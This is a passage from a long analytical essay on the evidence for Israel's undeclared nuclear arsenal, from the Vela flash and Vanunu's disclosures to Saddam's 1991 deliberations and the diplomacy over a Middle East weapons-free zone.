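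Within weeks a panel of scientists working for the CIA found that the signals were "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere", according to Burr and Cohen (2016), in *Vela Incident*. President Carter's science adviser convened another panel, under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1980 it concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, although it couldn't rule it out. The satellite's two bhangmeters had disagreed about the second flash in a way they had not done in earlier tests. Two sensors side by side should record a distant explosion alike, so the panel suspected something small and close, perhaps debris that a tiny meteoroid had knocked off the satellite and that glinted in the sun as it drifted past.

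Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations", a remark quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Aresnal*. He relied on the underwater sound. The political considerations he had in mind were evidently that an Israeli test would have broken both the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests and Golda Meir's promise to Nixon, and that Carter would have had to consider cutting off aid under the two-year-old Glenn amendment. This doesn't show that the panel's scientists were dishonest, but Carter seems to have privately doubted their conclusion. In February 1980 he wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb near the southern end of Africa.

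In 2017 the physicists Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer reopened the question. They examined the satellite's shape and found that most debris from a collision would have flown out of the sensors' view, because solar panels covered most of the surface. They attributed the mismatch between the sensors to the satellite's age. Its background readings were also abnormal when engineers tested the system after the event.

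The following year De Geer and Wright (2018), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, examined evidence beyond the satellite data. Laboratories had found iodine-131 in the thyroid glands of some Australian sheep. Nuclear fission produces this isotope, and half of it decays every eight days, so the sheep must have absorbed it recently. De Geer and Wright calculated that fallout from a small explosion in the southern Indian Ocean could have passed over the sheep as they grazed. They also used declassified letters describing the underwater sounds. The light, the iodine and the sound were all consistent with one place and time, and De Geer and Wright considered the combination a "strong indicator" of a nuclear explosion.

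That seems a better explanation than a meteoroid, but some doubts remain. The reports on the underwater sound are still classified, so De Geer and Wright had to work from other people's descriptions of them. American aircraft sampled the air after the flash and found no radioactive debris. And finding iodine "consistent with" a fallout plume doesn't rule out other sources.

Even if the Vela flash of 1979 was certainly a nuclear explosion, nothing in the light, the sheep or the sound points to Israel in particular. People suspect Israel, perhaps working with South Africa, because they already think it had bombs and a reason to test a new design, so using the flash as strong proof of those bombs would be circular. To use invented numbers, an observer in 1979 who was 90% sure of the bombs, and who thought such a flash two and a half times as likely if Israel was armed than if it was not, should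 then have become about 96% sure. The event matters more for what it might show about Israel's weapons and promises than as evidence that the weapons exist.

### Vanunu's photographs

Outsiders had lacked an account from inside Dimona that was independent of the CIA until Mordechai Vanunu provided one. He worked there as a technician from November 1976 to October 1985, partly in the underground plutonium separation plant that American visitors had never found. On two consecutive nights in September 1985 he secretly took about sixty colour photographs, including some of a control room and of mock-up bomb parts. *The Sunday Times* published his story on 5 October 1986.

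The newspaper had first asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to question Vanunu at length. It also showed Vanunu's evidence to Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear bombs. They could check whether the chemistry was right, whether the photographed equipment suited the purpose Vanunu described, and whether he knew about as much as a technician should. Both were persuaded, and Taylor said there should no longer be any doubt that Israel was a nuclear weapons state and had been for at least a decade.

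The most thorough check came much later. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, built a computer model of the reactor and compared it with the transcripts of Vanunu's interviews. Much of their argument is simple arithmetic:

1. Vanunu said that the liquid in one unit of the plant held about 175 milligrams of plutonium and 450 grams of uranium per litre, and flowed at 20.9 litres an hour.
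2. He also said that the plant ran around the clock but closed for maintenance from July to October. That leaves 242 days, enough to produce about 21 kilograms of plutonium a year.
3. At that ratio of plutonium to uranium, making 20 kilograms would take about 51 tonnes of uranium fuel a year. Vanunu said each load stayed in the reactor for three months. Allowing for the shutdown, that means three loads a year of about 17 tonnes each.
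4. The measurements that American scientists brought back from Dimona in 1961 imply a load of only 8.5 tonnes, half as much. But those measurements include a fuel rod 3.56 centimetres thick, and Vanunu remembered rods of "two inches". Rods of that thickness hold almost exactly twice as much uranium.

A man inventing all this would have had to make up a flow rate, a work calendar and a rod size that agreed with one another and with an American report he is unlikely to have seen. This agreement seems to me more convincing than the photographs, which somebody could have staged.

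Vanunu's best-known figure, for plutonium production, is less certain. He said that workers cast nine 130-gram "buttons" of plutonium a week, or about 40 kilograms over the working year. He also said that each bomb contained about 4.4 kilograms, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Plutonium Production*. A plant working at that rate could supply nine bombs a year, or 90 to 180 over ten to twenty years. These figures raised estimates to 100 or even 200 weapons, from the CIA's last public figure of 10 to 20.

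Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think the figure of 40 kilograms a year is most likely wrong, because producing that much would have taken more fuel and power than the reactor's design could plausibly allow. They suggest that some of the buttons contained old plutonium, which Israel was recasting for better weapons without telling its technicians. Their own figure of 20 kilograms a year also has a weakness, because it requires a reactor running at 70 to 90 megawatts, against an official 26, and satellite pictures show no new cooling towers since 1971. They assume that Israel improved the cooling equipment inside.

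By their figures, Dimona had made about 390 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1986, enough for some 90 bombs of the kind Vanunu described. Even the corrected account meant that the arsenal was several times larger than most people had imagined. It was also more advanced, because Vanunu described the production of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of a nuclear explosion. The evidence available in 1986 was strong enough to end serious doubts about the arsenal.

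### Whether the prosecution confirmed the story

Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome and kidnapped him before the story appeared. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Many people took this as the confirmation that Israel had refused to give, and they were partly right. Governments do not usually go to such lengths over someone who has invented his story, and the trial removed any doubt that Vanunu had worked at Dimona and brought out real secrets.

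Vanunu's prosecution did much less to confirm the details of his account. Israel would have wanted to punish anyone who smuggled a camera into Dimona, whatever the plant was making and however badly that person had misunderstood it. The judges did not endorse the figure of 40 kilograms of plutonium a year.

The sentence also counts against a theory popular at the time, that Israel had planted Vanunu to advertise its bomb without admitting to it. He spent more than eleven years in solitary confinement, which he is unlikely to have agreed to. A subtler version, in which security officials noticed the leak and let it happen, is harder to exclude, though there is no good evidence for it.

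Vanunu's punishment has made later evidence scarcer. Kristensen and Korda (2022), who estimate the size of nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, write that it left other insiders reluctant to speak on the record. We can therefore infer very little about whether Vanunu was right from the fact that no second technician has come forward to support or correct him.

### Olmert's slip

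In December 2006, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert told a German television interviewer that Iran was "aspiring to have nuclear weapons, as America, France, Israel, Russia". His spokeswoman said he had meant to list responsible countries, not nuclear ones. A few days earlier, Robert Gates, about to become the American secretary of defense, had also named Israel among the nuclear powers around Iran.

Olmert's remark had almost no value as evidence, because hardly anyone still doubted that the arsenal existed. It still caused an uproar in Israel, where some opposition politicians called on him to resign. They objected that a prime minister had come close to acknowledging the arsenal, not that he had revealed a secret. His office responded by repeating Israel's usual pledge, and other governments accepted the correction and did not pursue the matter.

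### Counting warheads from plutonium

Once outsiders were sure that the arsenal existed, they began to argue about its size. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) collected estimates ranging from about 80 weapons to about 400, including one of 200 from Colin Powell, a former secretary of state. Most analysts start by estimating how much plutonium Dimona has made and dividing by the amount in one bomb.

Both numbers are uncertain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, gives a stock of 750 to 1,110 kilograms, and reckons that this is potentially enough for 187 to 277 weapons, or one for every 4 kilograms. Other analysts allow 5 kilograms, to cover losses in processing, while a skilled designer might manage with 2. The choice makes a large difference:

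| Plutonium stock | Weapons at 5 kg each | Weapons at 4 kg each | Weapons at 2 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 kg | 150 | 187 | 375 |
| 870 kg | 174 | 217 | 435 |
| 1,110 kg | 222 | 277 | 555 |

The middle row uses the estimate for the start of 2025 from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kristensen and Korda (2026) also publish their count of Israel's warheads in the yearbook, in *World nuclear forces*.

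The size of Israel's plutonium stock is uncertain mainly because of tritium. About 5.5% of tritium decays every year, so a country with 100 warheads, each holding about 10 grams, would need about 55 grams a year to replace the loss. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculate that Dimona could make about that much. Israel therefore has a reason to keep the reactor running even if it wants no more bombs, and may have been running it in a way that yields less plutonium. Outsiders don't know whether or when production slowed. If it never did, Dimona had made up to 1,070 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2020. If production fell by half in 1997, the total was about 830 kilograms, and if it fell by half in 1987, about 730.

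The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that Israel has 90 warheads. So do Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists, in a study published in November 2026 and summarised in Israel National News' *Study* (2026). They cite a stock of 800 to 1,000 kilograms of fissile material, enough in theory for 160 to 250 weapons. But they argue that Israel probably keeps some of it as a strategic reserve, and that the number of warheads also depends on how many missiles, aircraft and submarines can carry them.

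In their SIPRI estimate, Kristensen and Korda assign 50 warheads to Jericho missiles, 30 to aircraft and 10 to cruise missiles on submarines. This involves a good deal of judgement. For example, they assume that about 50 of the roughly 125 Israeli aircraft that might be able to carry nuclear bombs have that role. They warn that the estimates come with "a considerable degree of uncertainty".

The argument for a warhead count well below what Israel's plutonium would allow is sound, since a country with 50 missiles has little use for 200 missile warheads. The figure of 90 deserves less confidence than its popularity suggests. Kristensen helped write both the SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists estimates, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists his work among its sources, so the three amount to roughly one opinion. Dimona's plutonium would also have allowed about 90 bombs by the end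 of 1986, around the time when Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think Israel may have had all it needed. This match is encouraging but could easily be a coincidence.

### New construction at Dimona

Satellite pictures have become the main source of new evidence. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle report that images since 2021 show the largest construction project at Dimona in decades, with an excavation several storeys deep and access tunnels near the reactor. Images from 2026 also show a new circular structure, about as wide as the existing reactor.

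Kristensen and Knight-Boyle say there is no evidence yet that Israel is building a second reactor. The construction at Dimona may be meant to keep the old reactor running, since it is nearing the end of its intended life and Israeli officials have said they want to run it until 2040. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* repeats their warning against drawing firm conclusions from commercial satellite images.

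Other specialists have drawn firmer conclusions from earlier satellite images of Dimona. In 2025 the Associated Press showed the images to seven experts, who all connected the construction with the nuclear weapons programme, according to Israel Hayom's *Satellite images reveal Israel builds new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center* (2025). Three thought the location, size and underground floors strongly suggested a new heavy-water reactor, while the other four were less sure. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the more confident, called his judgement "circumstantial" in remarks reported by the Arms Control Association.

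A new reactor would not necessarily mean a larger arsenal. Edwin Lyman, a physicist quoted in JNS's *Satellite images reveal new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center*, said Israel might want one simply to replace its decaying tritium.

### "Foreign sources"

Israelis can read all of this in their own newspapers. On 24 November 2026 ynet, the country's most popular news site, covered the new study, including the number of warheads, the types of aircraft and missiles, and an annotated satellite picture of Dimona. The article, *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* ("New circular structure in Dimona") (2026), includes a note that the military censor had approved its details for publication.

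Israeli journalists must submit articles on certain security subjects to the censor, whose powers go back to emergency regulations from British rule. On nuclear weapons, the "foreign sources" rule lets them report what foreign experts or newspapers think, but not state it as fact themselves. After *The Sunday Times* printed Vanunu's story in London, Israeli newspapers could quote it.

The censor's approval of an article does not confirm its claims, even though the official who read it knows the truth. The censor passes foreign estimates of 80 warheads and of 400, which cannot both be right, so approval shows only that the claim came from abroad. If the censor passed only the right number, or blocked only that one, readers could soon work out the size of the arsenal from what was missing.

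The authorities are much harder on Israelis who speak from their own knowledge. Yitzhak Yaakov, the retired officer who had described the 1967 plan for a demonstration explosion in Sinai, was 75 when police arrested him in 2001 for passing on secrets. A court gave him a suspended sentence. He could have repeated any foreign estimate, but his own account was dangerous because he had first-hand knowledge and readers might have taken it as coming from the state. Avner Cohen published *Israel and the Bomb* in New York in 1998, after a long dispute with the censor over an earlier manuscript, and faced questioning when he later returned to Israel.

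The arrangement weakens Israel's deterrence very little, since officials in Cairo or Tehran can read the same estimates as everyone else without any Israeli official having to vouch for them. It disadvantages Israeli citizens more, because they can learn roughly how many warheads their country is thought to have only from foreigners' guesses, which they can't use to hold a minister to account for a programme that nobody has officially confirmed.

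## Iraq and the 1991 Gulf War

Historians know far more about Saddam Hussein's private views than about Anwar Sadat's. Egypt keeps its records closed, so historians have to guess at much of what Sadat thought about Israel's bomb. Saddam, who ran Iraq from the late 1970s until 2003, recorded many of his meetings. American forces captured the recordings, along with millions of other state records, during and after the invasion that overthrew him.

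### The recordings and their limits

The main study of what these records show about Israel is Brands and Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011). It uses documents from the Conflict Records Research Center, an archive at the National Defense University in Washington where Palkki was deputy director. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains long translated extracts from the recordings.

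The archive closed in 2015. Chardell (2023), who used its material for *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, warns that the English translations are poor and that most of the Arabic originals are missing. The records are thinnest on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, Saddam told his staff not to document secret projects and later appointed a committee to erase the papers on these weapons.

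Saddam may sometimes have been speaking for posterity. *The Saddam Tapes*, by Woods, Palkki and Stout, quotes him remarking around 1991 that people trusted the prophets because "they recorded every incident". His advisers had also learned not to bring him bad news. Even so, recordings of a leader planning a war with his officials are better evidence than the second-hand remarks historians rely on for 1973.

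### A bomb to make conventional war possible

Saddam took it for granted that Israel had nuclear weapons. In a 1978 speech to military officials, he said that as soon as Arab armies began to deploy, Israel would threaten to hit them with the atomic bomb, and that Arabs without a bomb of their own would have to stop. He didn't question the number when Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, told him in April 1990 that Israel had 240 warheads, twelve for every Arab capital.

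On 27 March 1979, just after Egypt made peace with Israel, Saddam Hussein described to senior officials the war he hoped to fight. Iraq and Syria, perhaps with Jordan, would attack on the Golan Heights and fight for twelve months, accepting 50,000 dead. He did not expect to start within five years, and he first wanted the Soviet Union to provide "one weapon", which Iraq would use only if Israel attacked civilian targets in Iraq or Syria. Saddam reasoned that once each side could destroy the other's cities, Israel would have to fight without nuclear weapons, and the larger Arab armies could wear it down.

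Saddam imagined that the advance would end when his troops overlooked the Sea of Galilee and the Americans threatened to drop an atomic bomb if the troops moved another metre. He would reply, "Yes, thank you, we will stop," but would not withdraw. He expected a nuclear threat to deter him from going further but not to compel him to give up the territory he had taken.

Brands and Palkki conclude that Saddam wanted the bomb mainly for offensive purposes, which counts against the common view that states build nuclear weapons mostly to defend themselves. The 1979 recording supports their conclusion, but Saddam also had defensive reasons. In late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed his Osirak reactor, he told ministers that Baghdad "will be attacked by an atomic bomb one day". His housing minister reported at the same meeting that the government had finished 35 shelters against nuclear and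 chemical attack, each for 1,500 people, so it probably believed the danger was real.

Saddam's 1978 speech is the best evidence so far that Israel's arsenal discouraged an Arab leader from planning a conventional war, even one over occupied territory. Sadat had attacked in 1973, apparently assuming that Israel would not use the bomb to defend Sinai. Saddam expected Israel to threaten a nuclear strike as soon as Arab armies moved. Each man had to guess *q*, the chance that Israel would use its weapons, and their guesses differed widely.

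Israel's nuclear weapons may not have been what kept Iraq from invading. Iraq has no border with Israel, Saddam respected Israel's conventional forces, and from 1980 he was busy fighting Iran. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb* (2011) points out that he never worked out how to supply several divisions so far from Iraq. The arsenal also had a drawback for Israel, since it gave Saddam one of his main reasons for wanting a bomb.

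### The threat to burn half of Israel

By 1990 Saddam had a large chemical arsenal but still no nuclear weapon. Iraq had used more than 100,000 chemical munitions in its war with Iran and against Iraqi Kurds. In a broadcast speech on 2 April 1990, Saddam boasted of binary chemical weapons, which combine two less dangerous ingredients into a nerve agent, and said, "By God, we will make fire eat up half of Israel".

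Saddam threatened to burn half of Israel if Israel attacked Iraq first. Quoted without that condition, the threat sounds like a plan of attack. Chardell connects the speech with Saddam's fear that Israel was preparing to expand. That fear had grown with the mass immigration of Soviet Jews and after Israel's prime minister said the newcomers justified keeping the occupied territories.

Saddam gave much the same explanation in private. He told Arafat on 19 April that the speech had come out of a series of meetings with officers about what Iraq's missiles and aircraft could do, and how Iraq should respond if atomic bombs hit Baghdad. He said he would have preferred to wait, but Iraq needed "a strong position now". In an undated recording in the Wilson Center's digital archive, he told a Jordanian youth group that Iraq would answer an Israeli nuclear attack with nerve-gas missiles, and that it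 had not threatened to use nuclear bombs.

Saddam's threat therefore looks like an attempt at deterrence, using nerve gas in place of the nuclear weapons he lacked. He also promised to help any Arab state that Israel attacked, and in 1995 he told colleagues that this promise had saved Libya. His evidence was that the foreign press had seemed to be preparing the public for an Israeli strike on Libya, but none came. People who credit Israel's bomb with every Arab invasion that didn't happen also infer deterrence from the absence of an attack.

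### Warnings from Israel and the United States

Israeli officials replied with threats of their own, though none said that Israel had nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Threats During the Gulf War* (Pike, 1998) collects several of these threats. In July 1990 Yuval Ne'eman, the science minister, proposed threatening Saddam "with the same merchandise", which taken literally meant chemical weapons. In December Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir said that anyone who attacked Israel would be attacked "seven times more".

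Avihu Ben-Nun, the commander of the air force, gave the most explicit warning. On 15 January 1991 he told an American television interviewer that Saddam should regard a chemical attack on Israel as suicide. When the interviewer asked whether such an attack might bring a nuclear response, Ben-Nun answered "Maybe," and then, "Maybe that's what he should think about."

The United States gave its own warning on 9 January, when Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter in which President George H. W. Bush wrote that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction. Sagan (2000) calls the American policy "calculated ambiguity". Everyone knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, but its officials would not say whether it would use them in reply to a chemical attack.

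After the war had begun, Dick Cheney, the US secretary of defense, said that if Iraq used chemical weapons, the Israelis "might retaliate with unconventional weapons as well". American officials had usually avoided discussing Israel's nuclear weapons since 1969, even before Congress. "Unconventional" could have meant chemical, but Cheney had come close to making a nuclear threat on Israel's behalf while Israel itself stayed silent.

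### The missile attacks

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991. At about that time Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would fire missiles at Tel Aviv and other Israeli cities. Aziz asked whether he meant conventional missiles. Saddam said yes and added that Iraq would use its other warheads "in return for the warheads they use".

Saddam was sure that Israel had the bomb but knew little about how Israel would deliver it. He expected Israel to fire conventional missiles back and insisted that it had American Pershings, which it did not, while several advisers called out the right name, Jericho. They then discussed whether a Pershing could reach Baghdad.

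Golov counts 43 missiles fired at Israel, none of them with chemical or biological warheads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay reports roughly 4,000 buildings damaged, several hundred people injured and twenty dead, nearly all from heart attacks or misused gas masks. Iraq also fired at the reactor at Dimona but did not damage it, and described the attack as revenge for Osirak. Iraqi engineers had filled one of the warheads with cement instead of explosive, in honour of Palestinian stone-throwers.

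The usual explanation for Saddam's attacks on Israel is that he wanted it to retaliate, because Egypt, Saudi Arabia and other Arab states would then have found it hard to stay in the coalition. A recording in which he told his advisers, "Let us involve Israel in the fight," supports this. He was hoping for conventional retaliation, the threat of which usually deters small attacks.

That left only nuclear retaliation to stop him. Saddam thought Israel was unlikely to use nuclear weapons in response to conventional explosives, and even less likely to do so because it would fear a chemical attack in return. In the *p* × *q* × *L* model, *p* was close to one, *q* was close to zero, and the gain *G* included the response that Israel would usually threaten, and a public Israeli declaration would not have changed any of these terms.

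### Why Iraq held back its chemical warheads

Iraq had chemical warheads for its missiles. It declared 30 after the war, and had reportedly filled another 25 warheads with biological agents. In about the second week of January 1991, Saddam ordered his commanders to have both kinds of weapon ready by the 15th. He named Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets, and arranged for written orders in case he was killed. But he told his commanders to use the weapons only in case of "great necessity". Woods and colleagues took the transcript of these orders from an American government report and did not have the recording, so individual words may be unreliable.

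#### Doubts about the warheads

Perhaps Saddam doubted that the warheads would work. Hussein Kamil, his son-in-law and the head of the weapons programme, told him in that meeting that spraying from aircraft would do a thousand times more harm than missiles. Saddam worried that the enemy would intercept both, and wanted to use them together. But Kamil assured him that the warheads were ready. Kamil may have been exaggerating, as people around Saddam often did, but Saddam's decision depended on what he himself believed. In a 2010 talk summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, Palkki argued that technical trouble did not fully explain the decision, noting that Iraq's ordinary missiles were reaching Israel and Saudi Arabia.

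#### Fear of the United States

Two of Saddam's senior officials later said that fear of American nuclear weapons had stopped Iraq from using chemical weapons. Aziz told United Nations officials in 1995 that he had understood Bush's letter as a nuclear threat. Kamil, who defected that August, told American intelligence that the Iraqi command was convinced the United States would respond to a chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons.

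Neither Aziz nor Kamil is an ideal witness. Aziz had a motive to present Iraq as easy to deter, because that would make other countries worry less about any weapons Iraq still had. Kamil said he had strongly opposed using chemical weapons, yet in the January transcript he urges Saddam to add refineries and water plants to the list of chemical and biological targets. Iraq also burned Kuwait's oil wells, even though Bush's letter had threatened the same response if it did.

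Better evidence comes from before the war. In November 1990 an adviser suggested publicly repeating the April threat. Izzat Ibrahim, Saddam's deputy, thought it dangerous to reveal that Iraq intended to use chemical weapons. Aziz agreed, saying, "We would give them an excuse for a nuclear attack." The adviser replied that the same was true of Israel. Saddam answered, "We will strike them with everything." They were discussing whether to announce the weapons, not whether to use them, but Ibrahim and Aziz were clearly worried about a nuclear reply.

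Palkki makes a good objection to giving American nuclear threats too much credit. Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons whatever he did, and he rehearsed the evacuation of Baghdad in preparation. A threat deters only to the extent that obeying it makes the punishment less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Saddam put the chance of an American nuclear strike at 20% if he withheld his chemical weapons and 30% if he used them. Only the extra 10 percentage points would give him a reason to withhold them.

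Palkki applies similar reasoning to the fear of an advance on Baghdad. Baker had also warned that the United States would seek to remove the regime if Iraq used such weapons, but Saddam believed that Washington had wanted to do so since the late 1970s. This objection seems weaker, because Saddam could believe that and still worry that a chemical attack would persuade Washington to send an army.

#### Fear of Israel

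Ben-Nun was certain after the war that Saddam had held back "only because he feared our retaliatory response". American intelligence analysts also thought Iraq was convinced that Israel had nuclear and chemical weapons and would use them. The recordings confirm that Saddam believed Israel had the weapons. His promise to use special warheads only "in return for the warheads they use" is consistent with fear of Israeli retaliation, but he didn't give that as his reason.

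Golov thinks American and Israeli deterrence played only a minor part. He argues that Saddam planned to fire unconventional weapons at Israel under certain conditions that never arose. But deterrence may have shaped those conditions, since a leader who decides to fire chemical weapons only in reply to an unconventional attack, or in extreme need, may be afraid of what would happen if he used them first.

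Saddam had another reason to save the weapons. In 1984 he told air force officers that threatening to use a "special weapon" could be worth more than using it. Bombing an enemy might bring 40% of the possible effect, he said, and threatening him 60%, "so why hit him?" The attacks on Israel may have seemed to prove him right, because they made people fear chemical weapons although he fired none. In 1995 he laughed about Israelis who had choked in their gas masks because they thought the first missile was chemical.

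Woods and colleagues say that it is "not entirely clear which, if any, of these factors mattered". The records do support the view that Saddam was keeping his chemical warheads in reserve, and that men close to him feared a nuclear response. They give the least support to technical doubts as an explanation. The effect of Israel's bomb can't be separated from that of America's, because either country could have responded to a chemical attack on Tel Aviv, and Saddam's advisers mentioned the two almost together. They treated Israel's arsenal, which it had never acknowledged, as just as real as the one the United States had declared since 1945.

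### Israel's decision not to retaliate

Israel did not retaliate for any of the 43 missiles. The United States was pressing it to stay out, the missiles killed few people, and retaliation would have given Saddam the wider war he wanted. Deterrence depends on what Saddam expected before he fired, so Israel's later choice not to retaliate does not count against its nuclear deterrent, though some argue that it does.

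Israel's restraint is therefore weak evidence of how it would have responded to nerve gas. It also doesn't show that Iraq's chemical weapons deterred Israel from using nuclear ones, as Saddam had hoped they would. To conclude that, we would need evidence that Israel would otherwise have been willing to answer conventional missiles with a nuclear attack.

Israel's decision not to retaliate may have affected how seriously others took its later threats. In 1990 Eliyahu Ben Elissar, who chaired the Israeli parliament's defence and foreign affairs committee, warned that after it fired its first missile Iraq "won't be the same Iraq any more". He did not limit the warning to chemical warheads. Months after the war, Israelis were still arguing about the lasting effects of having done nothing.

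## Egypt's treaty campaign and the other costs of silence

Iran proposed a nuclear-free zone for the Middle East in 1974, and Egypt became the proposal's main champion. When the UN Security Council set the terms for ending the 1991 Gulf War, it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and called this a step towards a Middle East without such weapons. Egyptian diplomats have argued ever since that Israel should take the next step. They want a treaty creating a zone whose countries all renounce these weapons and accept inspections.

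Israel says it shares the goal but that peace has to come first. The dispute has brought Israel decades of criticism at international meetings. Most of this criticism comes from Israel having the weapons and staying outside the NPT, though writers often attribute it to Israel's nuclear silence. Raz (2011), in *The Value of Nuclear Ambiguity in the Face of a Nuclear Iran*, points out that Egypt and other Arab governments are asking Israel to disarm. They don't want it to declare its arsenal and join the nuclear powers.

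### The 1995 bargain

The NPT came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. The United States wanted to make it permanent. Egypt threatened to oppose this as long as Israel remained outside the treaty.

To win over the Arab governments, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution that called for a Middle East zone and urged every state in the region to join the NPT. It did not name Israel or set a deadline. The members then extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, and Egypt lost its strongest leverage because it could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

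Israel lost more that year in a smaller forum, the working group on arms control and regional security that grew out of the Madrid peace conference. Israeli and Arab officials had been meeting there since 1992, and Israel had never before joined regional talks of this kind. Egypt insisted on discussing Israel's nuclear weapons, while Israel wanted to begin with smaller steps to build trust. The group stopped meeting in 1995 after six full sessions. INSS's *The NPT challenge to Israel* (2017) gives a less regretful Israeli view, that the talks were a formal setting where Arab states could put more pressure on Israel.

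### The conference that never met

In May 2010 the NPT's members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012. The United States supported the decision, although the final document singled out Israel. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office called the document "deeply flawed and hypocritical". According to The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity?*, a senior Israeli official considered the American vote "a troubling deviation" from earlier policy. In July President Obama tried to repair the damage by publicly promising that the United States would never ask Israel to undermine its own security.

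Finland agreed to host the conference, and its diplomat Jaakko Laajava began consulting governments in the region. In September 2012 the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, Shaul Chorev, announced that Israel would not attend, as RealClearWorld (2012) reported. Iran said in early November that it would attend. On 23 November the United States announced that the conference could not take place and that it would not support one in which any state faced "pressure or isolation". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes the statement. Russia, another organiser, had wanted to fix a new date no later than April 2013.

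Laajava did bring Israeli and Arab officials together five times in Switzerland between October 2013 and June 2014, for their first direct talks on the subject in about twenty years. Israel wanted the agenda to cover all the region's security problems and every decision to be made by consensus. The talks ended when the Arab representatives said they needed new instructions. Israel says it accepted two later invitations to meetings that never happened.

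Israel wrote in a paper for the 2015 review conference that it was not to blame for the lack of progress. The Arab states wrote in 2019 that Israel had impeded every serious effort to prepare a conference. Israel's account of the Swiss meetings is more detailed, and the Arab states don't respond to it in their paper. But a consensus rule would also have let Israel block any decision about its weapons, so it gave up little by being willing to talk.

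At the 2015 review conference, most members were ready to order a zone conference whether or not Israel agreed to the terms. The United States, Britain and Canada refused, so the review ended without an agreed document, and Netanyahu thanked Obama. Israel had made no concessions, but it had needed three friendly governments to block the document, and it owed the favour to a president whose Iran policy Netanyahu was publicly opposing.

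### Negotiating without Israel

The Arab states then took their proposal for the zone to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 2018 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to convene a conference every year until the participating states had written a treaty. Twenty-three states from the region attended the first session, in November 2019. Israel has not attended, and by 2024 the United States was the only invited observer that had never done so. United Nations (2026) records that 22 members attended the sixth session, in November 2025, along with observers from China, France, Russia and Britain.

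The members are still far from a treaty. Some want to require the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, while others insist that it remain voluntary. They agree that a state would have to join the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons before joining the zone. Israel would therefore have to disarm before the treaty gave it any protection, and it has always demanded the reverse order. Under one proposal, the treaty would take effect only after every invited member had ratified it, so Israel could block it by continuing to stay away.

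For now, by staying away, Israel loses only a say in the drafting. It also faces regular defeats in the General Assembly, which have no legal force. In 2025 a resolution calling on all countries in the region to work towards a zone passed by 173 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions. Another, calling on Israel to join the NPT and renounce nuclear weapons, passed by 145 to 6, with 30 abstentions. Some governments that favour a zone are therefore unwilling to single out Israel.

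The 2026 NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document. It was the third failure in a row, though this time the zone was not the main obstacle. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave the 1995 resolution its own section in his first draft (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*), and the last draft still had a section on the Middle East. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage about American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet never put the draft forward for adoption.

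In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) thinks other disputes could also have blocked the draft. The outcome was better for Israel than in 2010, because it produced no new demand and most of the attention fell on Iran. The next review is not due until 2031. Still, Israel has an interest in a strong NPT even though it refuses to join, because the treaty is one of the main things discouraging its neighbours from building their own bombs.

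### Osirak and the demand for inspections

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would make plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, while Israel had done neither. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which noted this difference, strongly condemned the raid and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.

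Arab governments still cite the resolution, and wrote in 2019 that it means Israel "must" accept safeguards on all its facilities, without conditions or negotiations. But the council only "called upon" Israel to do so and attached no penalty. The United States voted for the resolution and held up some fighter aircraft for a few weeks, and the IAEA's members cut off technical assistance to Israel. Israel kept its facilities closed, and the council did not enforce its request.

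Egypt and its allies have pursued the same demand at the IAEA in Vienna. In September 2010 American diplomats defeated an Egyptian-backed resolution about Israel's arsenal, *The Forward* reported. In September 2025 the agency's members called for full inspections in "all States in the Middle East", wording that covers Israel without naming it.

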